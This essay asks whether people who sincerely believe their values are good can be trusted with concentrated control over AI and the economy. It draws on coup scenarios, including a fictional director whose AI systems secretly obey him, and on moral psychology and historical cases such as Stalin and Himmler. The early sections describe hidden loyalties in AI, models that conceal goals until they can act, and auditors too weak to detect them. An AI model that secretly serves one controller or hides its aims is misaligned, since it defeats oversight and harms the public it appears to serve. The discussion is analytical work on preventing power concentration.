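# Can people who sincerely believe their values are good be trusted with concentrated control over AI and the economy?

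## What the question asks and how AI could concentrate control

Several companies and governments are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at most kinds of work. The people who direct such systems could become power-holders on a new scale. A power-holder is a person or small group that can decide matters for many others through office, ownership or command of AI. Some of the people closest to having this power say they would use it for everyone's good, and some of them probably mean it. Political philosophers have long asked whether that kind of sincere belief is a reason to trust a ruler. AI makes the question more pressing because it could produce concentrated control, meaning control held by so few people that nobody else can reliably stop or reverse their decisions.

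Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, AI strategy researchers at Forethought, imagine one such power-holder in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In their story, set in 2030, the US government merges the country's most advanced AI work into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority over it. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. As the project approaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field), he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. On the advice of an AI that nobody else can consult, he arranges for later systems, including those the military uses, to secretly obey him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state,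 promising a "more rational governance structure".

Nothing in the story requires Reeves to be a villain. He could be a kind and conscientious man who dreads war and wants to help everyone. Suppose he is. Whether people can trust him still depends on five claims, which everyday talk about "good people" tends to run together:

- He is sincere. He really holds the values he professes, whether or not those values are good.
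- His values are good.
- His values stay good after he has held power for years.
- He judges well, both about facts and about moral questions on which thoughtful people differ.
- He is entitled to decide for people who object. This standing is called legitimacy, and a ruler can lack it while making excellent decisions.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. Reeves might pose as a hard-headed patriot because people in Washington expect it, while privately caring about all of humanity. He would be insincere but, on many views, no worse for it. He might sincerely hold a creed that most people would find monstrous. He might start out humane but care mainly about staying in office after ten years in which nobody contradicts him. He might keep his good values and misread the president's threat, which was a bluff that would have ended the conflict. Or he might keep them and be wrong about something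 that nobody in his circle thinks to question, as humane and educated Romans were wrong about slavery. Even if he got all of this right, the voters who elected the president could object that nobody had chosen Reeves.

Most dealings with powerful people depend little on any of these claims. A patient who lets a surgeon operate knows almost nothing about the surgeon's inner life, but the hospital can suspend the surgeon, a court can award damages and another surgeon can give a second opinion. The patient relies on the surgeon, which means counting on her to act well while other people can still stop her. Trust in a more demanding sense means counting on someone to act well when nobody can stop them. People under Reeves would have to trust him in this sense, whereas citizens of an ordinary democracy mostly just rely on their leaders.

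Trusting someone who cannot be removed from power requires more evidence than trusting someone who can. Voters who misjudge a president's character live with the mistake until the next election, but people who misjudge someone they cannot remove may live with it indefinitely, so they need to be right about all five claims in advance. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the chances were independent, all five would be true only about a third of the time. These figures are illustrative. The claims are surely not independent, since someone with good values probably takes more care over facts, and entitlement is hardly a matter of chance. But confidence in a person's sincerity settles only one of the five. Hadshar made a similar point in March 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers research organisation. She allowed that the head of an AI company who took over the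 world might then give everyone the vote out of real conviction, but she did not want to be in the position of finding out.

### Rulers and the people who could refuse

For most of history, almost nobody has been this free of other people's power to stop them. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse, work slowly or change sides. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Somebody has to persuade those people that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

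Military coups show how this dependence works. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a problem of shared expectations. No soldier wants to be on the losing side of a fight against other soldiers, so the plotters try to convince every unit that all the others have already accepted the new regime. They seize the radio station and a few important buildings and announce a victory. If nobody contradicts them, the other units go along, and a small part of the army can take power. But winning over the army is not always enough. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced widespread dissatisfaction and handed power back to a more democratic one, because the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation.

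Leaders who dismantle a democracy from within face the same constraint over a longer period. According to Davidson, they can rarely grab power brazenly because they need an ideology or justification that supporters can rally behind. The law also reinforces refusal. As *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out, people often expect human subordinates to question or even override illegal and unethical orders, such as a command to harm innocent civilians, and US Army doctrine and the statute of the International Criminal Court reflect that expectation. The AI company Anthropic similarly says, in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how its model Claude should behave, that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed "many hands" and that advanced AI could do that work instead.

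People's ability to refuse orders has never been a dependable check. The Khmer Rouge found enough people willing to help it kill about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But refusal does stop some bad orders, and it also warns the person who gave them that the orders may be wrong. Even a well-meaning ruler needs that warning. If Reeves had employed human engineers and they had resigned in protest, he would at least have learned that people he respected thought he was making a mistake.

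### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Writing in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three factors through which advanced AI could remove this check. All three presuppose AI well beyond what existed then, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence.

The simplest way AI could concentrate control is through an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A ruler has to win and keep human supporters, but developers could build loyalty into an AI system from the start. Forethought does not expect AI to be this obedient by default, because systems in armies and ministries will attract heavy scrutiny and many people will press for AI that follows the law. But it worries that this pressure will not be enough. Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, even if they have no plan to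 seize power, and they often have a respectable argument as well. For example, they can argue that military AI should take the US president's orders because the president is commander-in-chief. Anything subtler is hard to specify, because designers would have to decide in advance what a system does when two authorities disagree about what the law requires, and they might not have time to do so in a war or a pandemic.

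In one of the report's short scenarios, nobody intends any harm. Managers at an AI company train a system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical constraints, but the managers say these would hurt productivity, and the company ends up with an AI workforce that will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal. A leader would not need to control every military robot. Davidson suggested on AXRP that 10 per cent might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He also doubted that the text of the US Constitution would clearly forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president, although he thought its intention was clear.

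AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while furthering someone else's interests. Forethought considers executives at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiaries, with government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as other possibilities. Researchers have built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 it would have been very hard to give a prominent system such a goal without anyone noticing. Methods of concealment and detection will both improve, and it is not yet clear which will have the advantage. An auditor with weaker AI than the company it audits would start at a disadvantage. Hidden loyalties make it harder to decide whom to trust, because people would believe they were relying on an institution with rules and overseers when they were trusting one person, whose identity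 they might not know.

Exclusive access is the remaining factor. If everyone had the same superhuman AI strategists and hackers, rivals could keep one another in check. Access could narrow because fewer organisations build the best systems. Rising costs make this more likely (one estimate the report cites put the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027), and so would a government decision to merge the leading projects. Access could also narrow inside each organisation. Companies have good safety reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from the public and even from most of their own staff, but a chief executive or head of state is much better placed to demand an exemption. Precautions against misuse by outsiders can therefore leave the most dangerous tools with the people who are hardest to oversee.

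How far AI concentrates control depends largely on whether AI systems take over AI research from humans. If they do, each better generation would speed up work on the next, which could lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A small lead would then matter far more than it does at ordinary speeds. If progress ran ten times as fast as before, a company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to thirty months of earlier progress. The leader would also have the labour to exploit its lead. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that matched the human brain in efficiency, all working around the clock. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to file patents on an enormous scale or to shape national and international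 regulation in its favour.

Automating research would also narrow access to the best models within the company. Human researchers need those models to do their jobs, and they see what their colleagues are doing with them. If AI replaced the researchers, the few remaining executives might be the only people who know how capable the newest system is. The three factors also reinforce one another. Exclusive access to a brilliant adviser helps a leader get loyal systems adopted elsewhere, and an openly loyal research workforce makes hidden loyalties easier to create. The fictional Reeves proceeds roughly this way, without ever needing to win an argument with a colleague.

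Control could become concentrated in a few hands without a coup. Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on slower, messier routes, in which AI makes some people immensely rich, erodes workers' bargaining power and leaves the public struggling to understand events. In a scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but AI systems run by large technology companies help select the candidates, and a handful of people settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Her notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, sort existing checks on power into formal ones such as law and elections, the spread of money and military force among rivals, and softer ones such as access to information. Losing one makes the others easier to lose. Someone could gain concentrated control this way through a series of reasonable business decisions, without ever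 facing a choice that would alarm a decent person.

### An AI that does what its controller wants

Every scenario so far assumes that the AI does what its controller wants. An AI that reliably does this, whatever the controller wants, is intent-aligned. Much AI safety research tries to achieve this property, because an AI that pursues goals of its own could be catastrophic. But as Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said to Davidson about the president with a loyal robot army, "the AI technology that enables that is just alignment".

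Davidson concluded that alignment research would make a coup more likely only where people would otherwise have known that alignment was unsolved and avoided relying on robots. A president who wrongly believed the robots were loyal would stage the coup anyway, and would later lose power to them. That seems right, but it also means that making AI obedient does not protect against a coup by the person it obeys.

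An intent-aligned AI does what its controller intends, whether or not the controller wants the right things. People in human organisations can question or resist orders: a deputy asks whether the boss really meant it, the lawyers object, a clerk leaks the memo to a newspaper, or a soldier aims over the heads of the crowd. Well-meaning leaders often hate this resistance, with some reason, since lazy, corrupt or prejudiced subordinates ruin good policies as well as bad ones. An intent-aligned workforce would remove both the sabotage and the conscientious objections, so Reeves's kindness and his blind spots would both reach every citizen in full.

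Developers can build AI systems that refuse some orders. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors contrast "AI henchmen" with agents that refuse to violate a core set of constitutional and criminal prohibitions. O'Keefe explained in a Lawfare podcast that a henchman is perfectly loyal and willing to break the law for its principal. *Law-Following AI* (2025) gives their full argument. Anthropic asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Such designs restore a check on what a leader can carry out, and they are among several proposed protections against coups. But the developer chooses that check and trains it into the model, so its strength depends partly on who could order its removal. Forethought noted that in 2025, employees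 at AI companies already had access to internal versions of models with few safety guardrails.

### Doubts about extreme concentration

None of this is certain. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems but calls it far from guaranteed. AI might stop improving at the abilities that matter most, such as persuasion or AI research. Existing laws and institutions might be adequate. People who suspect that AI has aims of its own might hesitate to rely on it for a coup.

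Almost nobody wants extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now and would lose by it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, called this her main remaining doubt. Hadshar replied that people can only resist what they notice in time. Change might come too fast for institutions that evolved to work at human speed, and backroom deals might look like ordinary lobbying until it was too late. Elites who could object might be getting so rich from AI that they choose not to. She also observed that AI companies and the US government are already racing for dominance, although by Qureshi's reasoning nobody should want such a race. This last point is the strongest because it describes what people are doing now. Hadshar's worry about public confusion is more speculative, as she acknowledged, and AI might well make the public better informed.

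Competition between AI companies looks like a more solid obstacle. It has kept any one of them from a monopoly and gives customers alternatives, but the field is small. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. Arms manufacturers offer another encouraging precedent. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used its weapons to stage a coup, and he gave two reasons. The weapons needed soldiers, who were not loyal to the manufacturers, and several manufacturers would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI developer would not need to conspire with its competitors.

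Even strong competition protects against only some of the dangers. It makes a takeover by a single company less likely, but does much less to prevent one by a government. Qureshi suggested that even if several companies stayed evenly matched, their executives as a group might still hold far too much power. Hadshar agreed, and added that the group could also consist of government officials or a mix of the two. And a head of state could buy personally loyal AI systems from many competing suppliers, unless the suppliers agreed to refuse.

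A company that tried to seize a country would have to overcome its army, courts and police. But a government strong enough to contain every AI company could itself take concentrated control, and measures against one can help the other. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, would make a corporate plot harder but give officials more power to abuse. When asked whom to trust if the choice were unavoidable, Hadshar said there was no robust answer. Some people would rather have the US government as world dictator, and others would rather have Google.

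Sceptics also note that armies adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war, and that a slow institution forced to hurry may have no habit of careful vetting. Her answer depends on an emergency. Without one, slow procurement would give inspectors and legislators years to act.

Democratic institutions may prove tougher than these scenarios suggest. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* cited Norway, which was already a rich democracy when it found oil and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. The commenter admitted that this was a sample of one. Hadshar finds the example partly reassuring, but by her rough figures oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue, compared with 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway would therefore be a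 poor guide to a government that got most of its income from AI.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might spread capability beyond any company's control. A journalist or a court with a good open model can get expert analysis without asking a dominant developer. But open models do not come with the hardware needed to run ten million copies. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's products made up 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Hadshar also expects the very best models to stay in private or state hands. If AI research accelerated sharply, an open model a few months behind the best could be much less capable.

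Slower AI progress would rule out some scenarios but not others. Hadshar concedes that a company could hardly build a secret robot army without a very large intelligence explosion, but a president could fill the government and the army with personally loyal AI systems without one. In her view, gradual change might even give propaganda and wealth more time to have an effect. She thinks institutions would keep up only if life went on at roughly its present pace, which she does not expect.

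These doubts count most against the scenario in which a single person suddenly rules the world. They count less against one in which a small group rules and nobody else can stop it, and that is enough to raise the question of trust. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated control is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail. It also warns that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe, and some people think it would be safer if a few careful people controlled it.

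Hadshar argues that a new tyranny might not fall as past ones did, because it could reach lock-in, a state in which nobody can displace one set of rulers or values. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a regime with no rivals would face neither threat. An AI government could also keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that such a regime would last forever, but thinks that a hundred years of it, or even ten, would be reason enough to prevent it.

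## What sincere belief in one's own goodness shows

People who defend a powerful person often start by saying that the person means well. They may be right, but the person's sincerely held values may still be terrible.

A hypocrite professes values that he does not hold, or that he drops when nobody is looking. Self-deception is harder to detect, because the self-deceived person believes what he says about himself, though only because he avoids looking at the evidence against it. If Reeves announced that he had surrounded the White House to prevent a war while privately wanting the job, he would be a hypocrite. If he wanted the job but had persuaded himself that he wanted only peace, he would be deceiving himself, and he would seem sincere both to his colleagues and to himself.

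*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment in which Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked people to divide two tasks, one of which carried a reward, between themselves and a stranger. About half chose to toss a coin, which looks fair, but they tossed it in private, and nine in ten of them took the rewarded task. They still felt morally superior to the people who had taken that task without tossing a coin.

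Dong and colleagues ran a similar test online, with a five-minute task and a twenty-minute one. In their first study, 101 people chose to flip a coin, and 68 per cent of them reported a result that gave them the short task. If the coins were fair, more than a third of those who lost the toss must have misreported it. Across three studies, the researchers led some participants to feel morally superior. These participants were less likely to take the short task openly, but no less likely to cheat with the coin. Cheating saved only fifteen minutes of arithmetic, so the result is little direct evidence about rulers. It does suggest that feeling like a good person can make people behave better in public without making them more honest in private.

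### Consciences that are sincere and wrong

A power-holder who is neither a hypocrite nor self-deceived may still have a bad morality. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, asked what a conscience is worth when the morality behind it is bad. By a bad morality he meant one whose principles he deeply disapproved of. He admitted he could not prove his own were better, but he chose examples on which he expected his readers to agree. Someone with a bad morality sincerely accepts its principles and can find them as hard to live up to as other people find decent ones.

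Bennett's first example is Huckleberry Finn, the hero of Mark Twain's novel, who is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they get close to free territory, Huck's conscience begins to torment him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who has never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim. Huck thinks he has been weak and wicked. Bennett points out that all the reasons in the episode favor betraying Jim, and that Huck saves him only out of affection.

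Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, followed his principles despite feeling pity. He told a group of SS generals that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had nonetheless remained "decent fellows". When his physician, Felix Kersten, protested at the plan to destroy the Jews, Himmler agreed that it would cause great suffering and said that it would be a heavy burden for him. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to this inner conflict. This evidence comes from speeches to subordinates and a doctor's recollections, and some of it may be posturing. But Bennett plausibly reads Himmler as believing that only weak men stifled their pity, and as admiring those who kept it and still killed.

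Bennett's third example was Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who taught that God justly condemns people to eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. Bennett thought this morality worse than Himmler's. Yet Edwards tortured nobody, and spent his life preaching, writing philosophy and working as a missionary. His case matters for judging anyone about to gain great power, because a person who has never been able to act on his principles can have a clean record whatever those principles are.

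Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of Twain's novel, especially its final part, does not support the lesson Bennett drew from it. If Clarke is right, Bennett loses his most attractive example, but the point about sincerity does not depend on it, since Himmler and Edwards were real people.

Bennett also noticed that nobody can coherently call his own morality bad, just as nobody can coherently say that he holds a belief and that it is false. If you ask a power-holder whether his values are good, he will say yes, as Himmler would have. But Bennett thought a person can accept that some of his principles are probably mistaken and leave them open to correction.

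### What Stalin said in private

After the Soviet archives opened, historians stopped assuming that Joseph Stalin did not believe his own propaganda, though many people make the same assumption about tyrants in general. Priestland recalls in *Stalin as Bolshevik romantic* that it was once common to treat Stalin's Marxism as empty rhetoric covering the aims of a pragmatic state-builder.

Stephen Kotkin is writing a three-volume life of Stalin. In a public conversation published as Open Society Foundations' *Stalin/Putin* (2015), he said the most important fact about the formerly secret Soviet documents is that Communist leaders talked behind closed doors much as they did in public. They used the same categories and argued in the same way, and when they debated farm policy they talked endlessly about "kulaks", the supposedly rich peasants of their propaganda. Kotkin warned against taking even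 secret papers at face value, but he had no doubt that these men were Communists. He told Merrell Noden in *Faculty Book* (2016) that Stalin combined cold-blooded decisions with a "sincere commitment to social justice".

Stalin's early life also suggests that he believed in his cause. He was an excellent student at the seminary in Tiflis and could have expected a respectable career, but he gave it up for almost seventeen years of underground work, prison and exile, often begging acquaintances for money. Kotkin also doubts that the hunger for power can explain collectivisation, the campaign that forced some 100 million peasants into state-controlled farming. Between five and seven million people died in the resulting famine, more than half the country's livestock was lost, and the disaster shook Stalin's own dictatorship. A leader who cared only about keeping his position would have had good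 reason to stop. According to *The Leader and the System* (David-Fox, 2016), Stalin's Russian biographer Oleg Khlevniuk also treats ideology as a real cause of what Stalin did, and traces the regime's violence to Stalin's dogmatism.

Other historians disagree, some sharply. Gabriel Gorodetsky, reviewing Kotkin's second volume in Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues' *Roundtable XX-30* (2019), sees no proof that Stalin used ideological language in private at the Kremlin, except with officials of the Comintern, the international Communist organisation, and thinks geography and national interest explain Soviet foreign policy better. In the same roundtable, Jonathan Haslam argues that Stalin pursued ultimately Marxist-Leninist aims by realist means. Ronald Grigor Suny, in the Meduza interview *Bolshevik politics was warfare* (2023), says Stalin identified himself with the revolution, so that serving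 it became hard to distinguish from promoting himself. Fitzpatrick, in *Just like that* (2018), doubts that anyone can know what Stalin really thought, since he deliberately misled the public and carefully arranged his personal archive.

Gorodetsky's case rests mainly on diplomacy, where Stalin had the most reason to be flexible, whereas Kotkin's is strongest on the peasants. Both could be largely right. Closed meetings are also imperfect evidence, since a Politburo member who doubted the doctrine had every reason to keep quiet about it in front of Stalin. That applies less to Stalin himself. He probably did believe in the cause, though that does not explain everything he did. Fitzpatrick notes that Kotkin has no real explanation for the Great Purges of 1937 and 1938, when Stalin had loyal officials shot even though he could have dismissed them.

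Some historians think that Stalin used the famine deliberately to destroy Ukrainians, but Kotkin and Suny disagree. Fitzpatrick reports Kotkin's view that Stalin wanted grain and did not intend the deaths, but refused to ease the pressure when reports of starvation reached him. If that is right, millions died under a ruler who sincerely wanted social justice and had no wish to kill them.

### How people rate their own morals

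Himmler and Stalin are extreme cases, so they don't show whether most people who think well of themselves are at least roughly right. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tested a related belief, that one is morally better than other people. They asked participants recruited online to rate how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person, from 1 to 7, and how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality, ten ability and ten sociability, and half of each ten were undesirable. On average, participants rated themselves 5.93 for honesty and the average person 4.44. The gap was wider for trustworthiness, at 6.10 against 4.30.

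Part of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person is reasonable. People know much more about themselves than about strangers, so a careful person's guesses about strangers should be closer to the middle of the scale. To separate this reasonable part from the rest, Tappin and McKay measured how closely each of 270 participants' self-ratings matched the group's average self-rating. If most people describe themselves in much the same way, each person's self-rating is a good guide to the others, and they should rate others similarly. The match was closest for morality, because nearly everyone claimed the same virtues. From participants' ratings of the average person, Tappin and McKay then calculated how participants would have rated themselves if they had reasoned consistently.

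The researchers compared how much each set of ratings rose as traits became more desirable. For moral traits, each extra point of desirability added 0.76 to people's ratings of themselves but only 0.21 to their ratings of the average person. Self-ratings consistent with their ratings of others, after allowing for caution about judging strangers, would have risen by 0.25. Caution therefore justified only about 0.04 of the roughly 0.55 gap. For sociability, it explained the whole gap. Ninety per cent of participants rated their own moral traits more favourably than caution could justify.

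The participants may have been as honest as they claimed and merely judged everyone else too harshly. Tappin and McKay did not test how anyone behaved, and they mention that suspicion of strangers may be prudent, because trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest person. But a power-holder who thinks control is safer with him than with a rival relies on this same comparison between himself and other people. Tappin and McKay also cite earlier research in which violent criminals rated themselves as more moral than law-abiding members of the public.

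### What sincerity does to the odds

If nearly everyone sincerely believes they are good, a particular person's sincere belief is only weak evidence that their values are good. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 candidates for concentrated control, 700 have good values and 300 would do serious harm. Suppose also that 98 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second sincerely believe they are good. That makes 956 sincere candidates, of whom 686 have good values and 270 would do serious harm. The chance that a randomly chosen sincere candidate has good values is therefore about 72 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a candidate whose sincerity is unknown.

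Insincerity is much stronger evidence about a person's values than sincerity is. In the same example, only 44 candidates do not really think themselves good, and 30 of them are harmful, so learning that a candidate is pretending lowers the chance that their values are good from 70 per cent to about 32. Proven hypocrisy is therefore a much better reason to distrust someone than sincerity is to trust them.

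This result depends heavily on the assumption that 90 per cent of dangerous candidates think themselves good. If only 30 per cent did, learning that a candidate was sincere would raise the chance that the candidate is safe from 70 per cent to 88. How much sincerity counts as evidence therefore depends on how many of the people who do great harm believe in what they are doing. The examples of Himmler and Stalin suggest that some of the worst did. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also suggests this, since it finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800.

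Better evidence would be something that well-meaning people do much more often than harmful ones, and personal sacrifice is the obvious candidate. Someone who gives up money or safety for a cause is probably not faking, but Stalin gave up a career and went to prison for his. Sacrifice shows how strongly a person cares about a cause, but observers still have to judge the cause itself.

Accepting limits is harder for a harmful person to imitate. Cynics and zealots both want to be free to act when others object, so either would lose something by giving others the means to overrule or dismiss them. If 60 per cent of well-meaning candidates would accept such a limit and only 15 per cent of harmful ones would, acceptance would raise the chance that a candidate has good values from 70 per cent to about 90. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the limit is real. A power-holder gives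 up very little by making a promise he can cancel next year. A well-meaning person may also refuse a limit for fear that someone worse will overrule him, so refusal is weaker evidence of bad values than acceptance is of good ones.

A record of changing one's mind is also useful, depending on the kind of change. Bennett's example is the English poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and came close to pacifism after watching men die. What he saw forced him to give up a principle. Stalin changed his mind often too. According to Suny, he supported the provisional government in 1917 until Lenin objected, and supported letting peasants run their own farms until grain ran short. These were changes of tactics, and when the peasants' suffering gave him a reason to reconsider, he pressed on. The most telling record would show a person giving something up because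 the people it hurt had convinced him he was wrong.

### Lewis's case against well-meaning tyrants

So far sincerity has looked like weak evidence of good values. The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis went further and argued that sincerity can make a tyrant worse. In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, he criticized the idea that the state should punish criminals only to cure them or to deter others, and never because they deserve it. He thought that good people who acted consistently on this idea could be as cruel as the greatest tyrants, and he would rather live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies". Some of the argument's premises could be true even if others are false.

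1. A tyrant who torments people for their own good does so with his conscience's approval, so guilt will not restrain him.
2. Greed can be satisfied, and a greedy man's cruelty sometimes sleeps. Improving other people is never finished.
3. The robber baron dimly knows that he is doing wrong and may repent. Lewis added this point in a passage reprinted in *C. S. Lewis Daily* (2013), where he compares the baron with an inquisitor who takes his own better impulses for temptations.
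4. A deserved punishment has a limit, because it has to fit the crime. A cure lasts until the people administering it decide that it has worked.
5. Anyone may say that a punishment is unjust, and English juries in the eighteenth century refused to convict when they thought penalties too harsh. Only another expert may say that a treatment is medically wrong, so the victim and the public lose their standing to object.
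6. Curing people against their will of something they do not regard as an illness puts them on a level with infants and domestic animals. It is an insult that plain robbery does not carry.

Himmler comes close to the inquisitor of the third premise, since he felt pity and believed that duty required him to act against it. The second premise is the weakest, because some greedy rulers never have enough. Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo for rubber and ivory for more than twenty years, until an international outcry forced him to give it up. The fourth and fifth premises concern rules and procedures more than motives. Neither would apply to a well-meaning ruler who kept to fixed sentences and let juries overrule him, and a greedy ruler could exploit the language of treatment just as easily. Lewis himself warned that bad rulers would find the theory a fine instrument of tyranny.

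He also claimed only that such a tyranny "may be" the most oppressive, and his comparison begins with a tyrant who is already tormenting people. It doesn't show that sincere rulers do more harm on average than greedy ones. Many sincere rulers would want things their subjects also want, and would have no reason to torment anyone.

Defenders of the well-meaning ruler can also argue that he isn't tempted to harm people for profit, for example by stealing from them or selling off public land. Because he wants his policy to help people, evidence that it hurts them gives him a reason to stop. A robber baron who never cared whether people were hurt would have no such reason. A village petitioning for grain might therefore do better with the well-meaning ruler.

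A Soviet peasant who reasoned this way in 1932 would have been wrong, because Stalin received the reports of starvation and kept taking the grain. Kersten told Himmler that the suffering was unthinkable, and Himmler agreed but carried on. The reply to Lewis works for rulers like Owen, who treat what they see as evidence against their principles, but not for rulers who have decided in advance that distress is necessary. It also requires someone like Kersten to bring the ruler bad news, and a ruler whose staff consists of obedient AI systems might have no one to do this.

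### Ruling out malevolent people

Sincerity is most useful for ruling out people who want to do harm or do not care whether they do. Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) argues that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that such people could do even more damage with advanced technology. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the "dark tetrad", which is those three traits plus Machiavellianism, and suggest developing better ways to measure it.

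A sadist who promises to use AI for everyone's benefit is lying, and so is a schemer who sees the public only as a means to his own advancement. Observers could rule out both if they could establish that a candidate truly wanted other people to flourish. That would be very useful, because a well-meaning person who makes a mistake at least wants to know about it, while no argument gives someone who enjoys other people's suffering a reason to stop causing it.

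Sincerity is hard to establish, because manipulative people are good at faking it in interviews and speeches. A narcissist, on the other hand, may honestly believe that he is the best person to look after everyone. A cruel person can also be sincere, if he finds a creed that tells him his victims deserve to suffer. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* contrasts malevolent people, who may enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers, but acknowledges that the two may not be clearly separable.

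## Belief systems that justify themselves

Himmler and Stalin did not change course when they heard how much suffering they were causing, because they already had a way to interpret it within their beliefs. Beliefs like these are most dangerous in people who also think the world needs them to be in charge.

A self-justifying ideology is a belief system that treats its holders' power as serving the good and explains objections away as ignorance, bad faith or enmity. Someone who has one believes that:

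- some good, such as national survival or the end of poverty, matters more than anything that might conflict with it;
- only he, or his party, church or company, can secure that good, so he must have power;
- people who oppose him show, by opposing him, how badly the world needs him to have it.

The first two beliefs can be reasonable and even true. The supreme good, whether religious, nationalist, socialist or liberal, can be a real good. Stopping an epidemic may matter more than anything else for a while, and the only navigator in a lifeboat should steer. The third belief causes most of the harm, because it leads people to dismiss the objections that would usually show them the other two are false. If the passengers shout that the boat is heading for rocks, a navigator who holds the third belief will dismiss the warning as panic from people who know nothing about navigation.

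### How a belief survives objections

In *How Convenient!* (2012), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman asked why strange belief systems hold up so well against contrary evidence. They noticed similar defences in doctrines that otherwise have little in common. A conspiracy theorist, for example, can say that the lack of evidence shows how thorough the cover-up was. A strict Freudian can treat a patient's disagreement as resistance, which the theory predicts. Boudry and Braeckman doubted that believers usually invent these defences on purpose. People rationalise easily, and a doctrine that includes an answer to its critics is likely to outlast one that doesn't. A sincere ruler may therefore have picked up such a defence along with the doctrine without noticing.

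Suppose a governor is 70 per cent sure that his new grain policy helps the villages. He thinks villagers have a 20 per cent chance of protesting against a policy that helps them and an 80 per cent chance of protesting against one that hurts them. A protest should then cut his confidence to about 37 per cent. But suppose he follows an ideology in which good policies enrage hidden enemies, so he thinks even a helpful policy has a 90 per cent chance of causing protest. The same protest now raises his confidence slightly, to about 72 per cent. Stalin taught a similar doctrine from 1928, saying that class enemies would fight harder as the country came closer to socialism, which made resistance in the villages look like a sign of progress.

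If the governor counts protest as evidence for his policy, he must count calm as evidence against it to be consistent. In this example, a quiet harvest would lower his confidence to 54 per cent. A governor who takes protest as proof of sabotage and calm as proof of contentment is making a mistake, because no set of probabilities allows both. Observers can check for this by asking him in advance what he would expect to see if he were wrong. If he can't think of anything, they can't learn anything about the villages from his confidence.

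### Conviction and fanaticism

Many admirable people are very hard to argue out of their moral views. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021), by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, reviews research on attitudes that people hold as matters of right and wrong. People regard these attitudes as objectively and universally true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them. People with stronger moral convictions about an issue are more likely to volunteer and take part in politics, but they also tolerate disagreement less and are more reluctant to let a procedure settle the issue.

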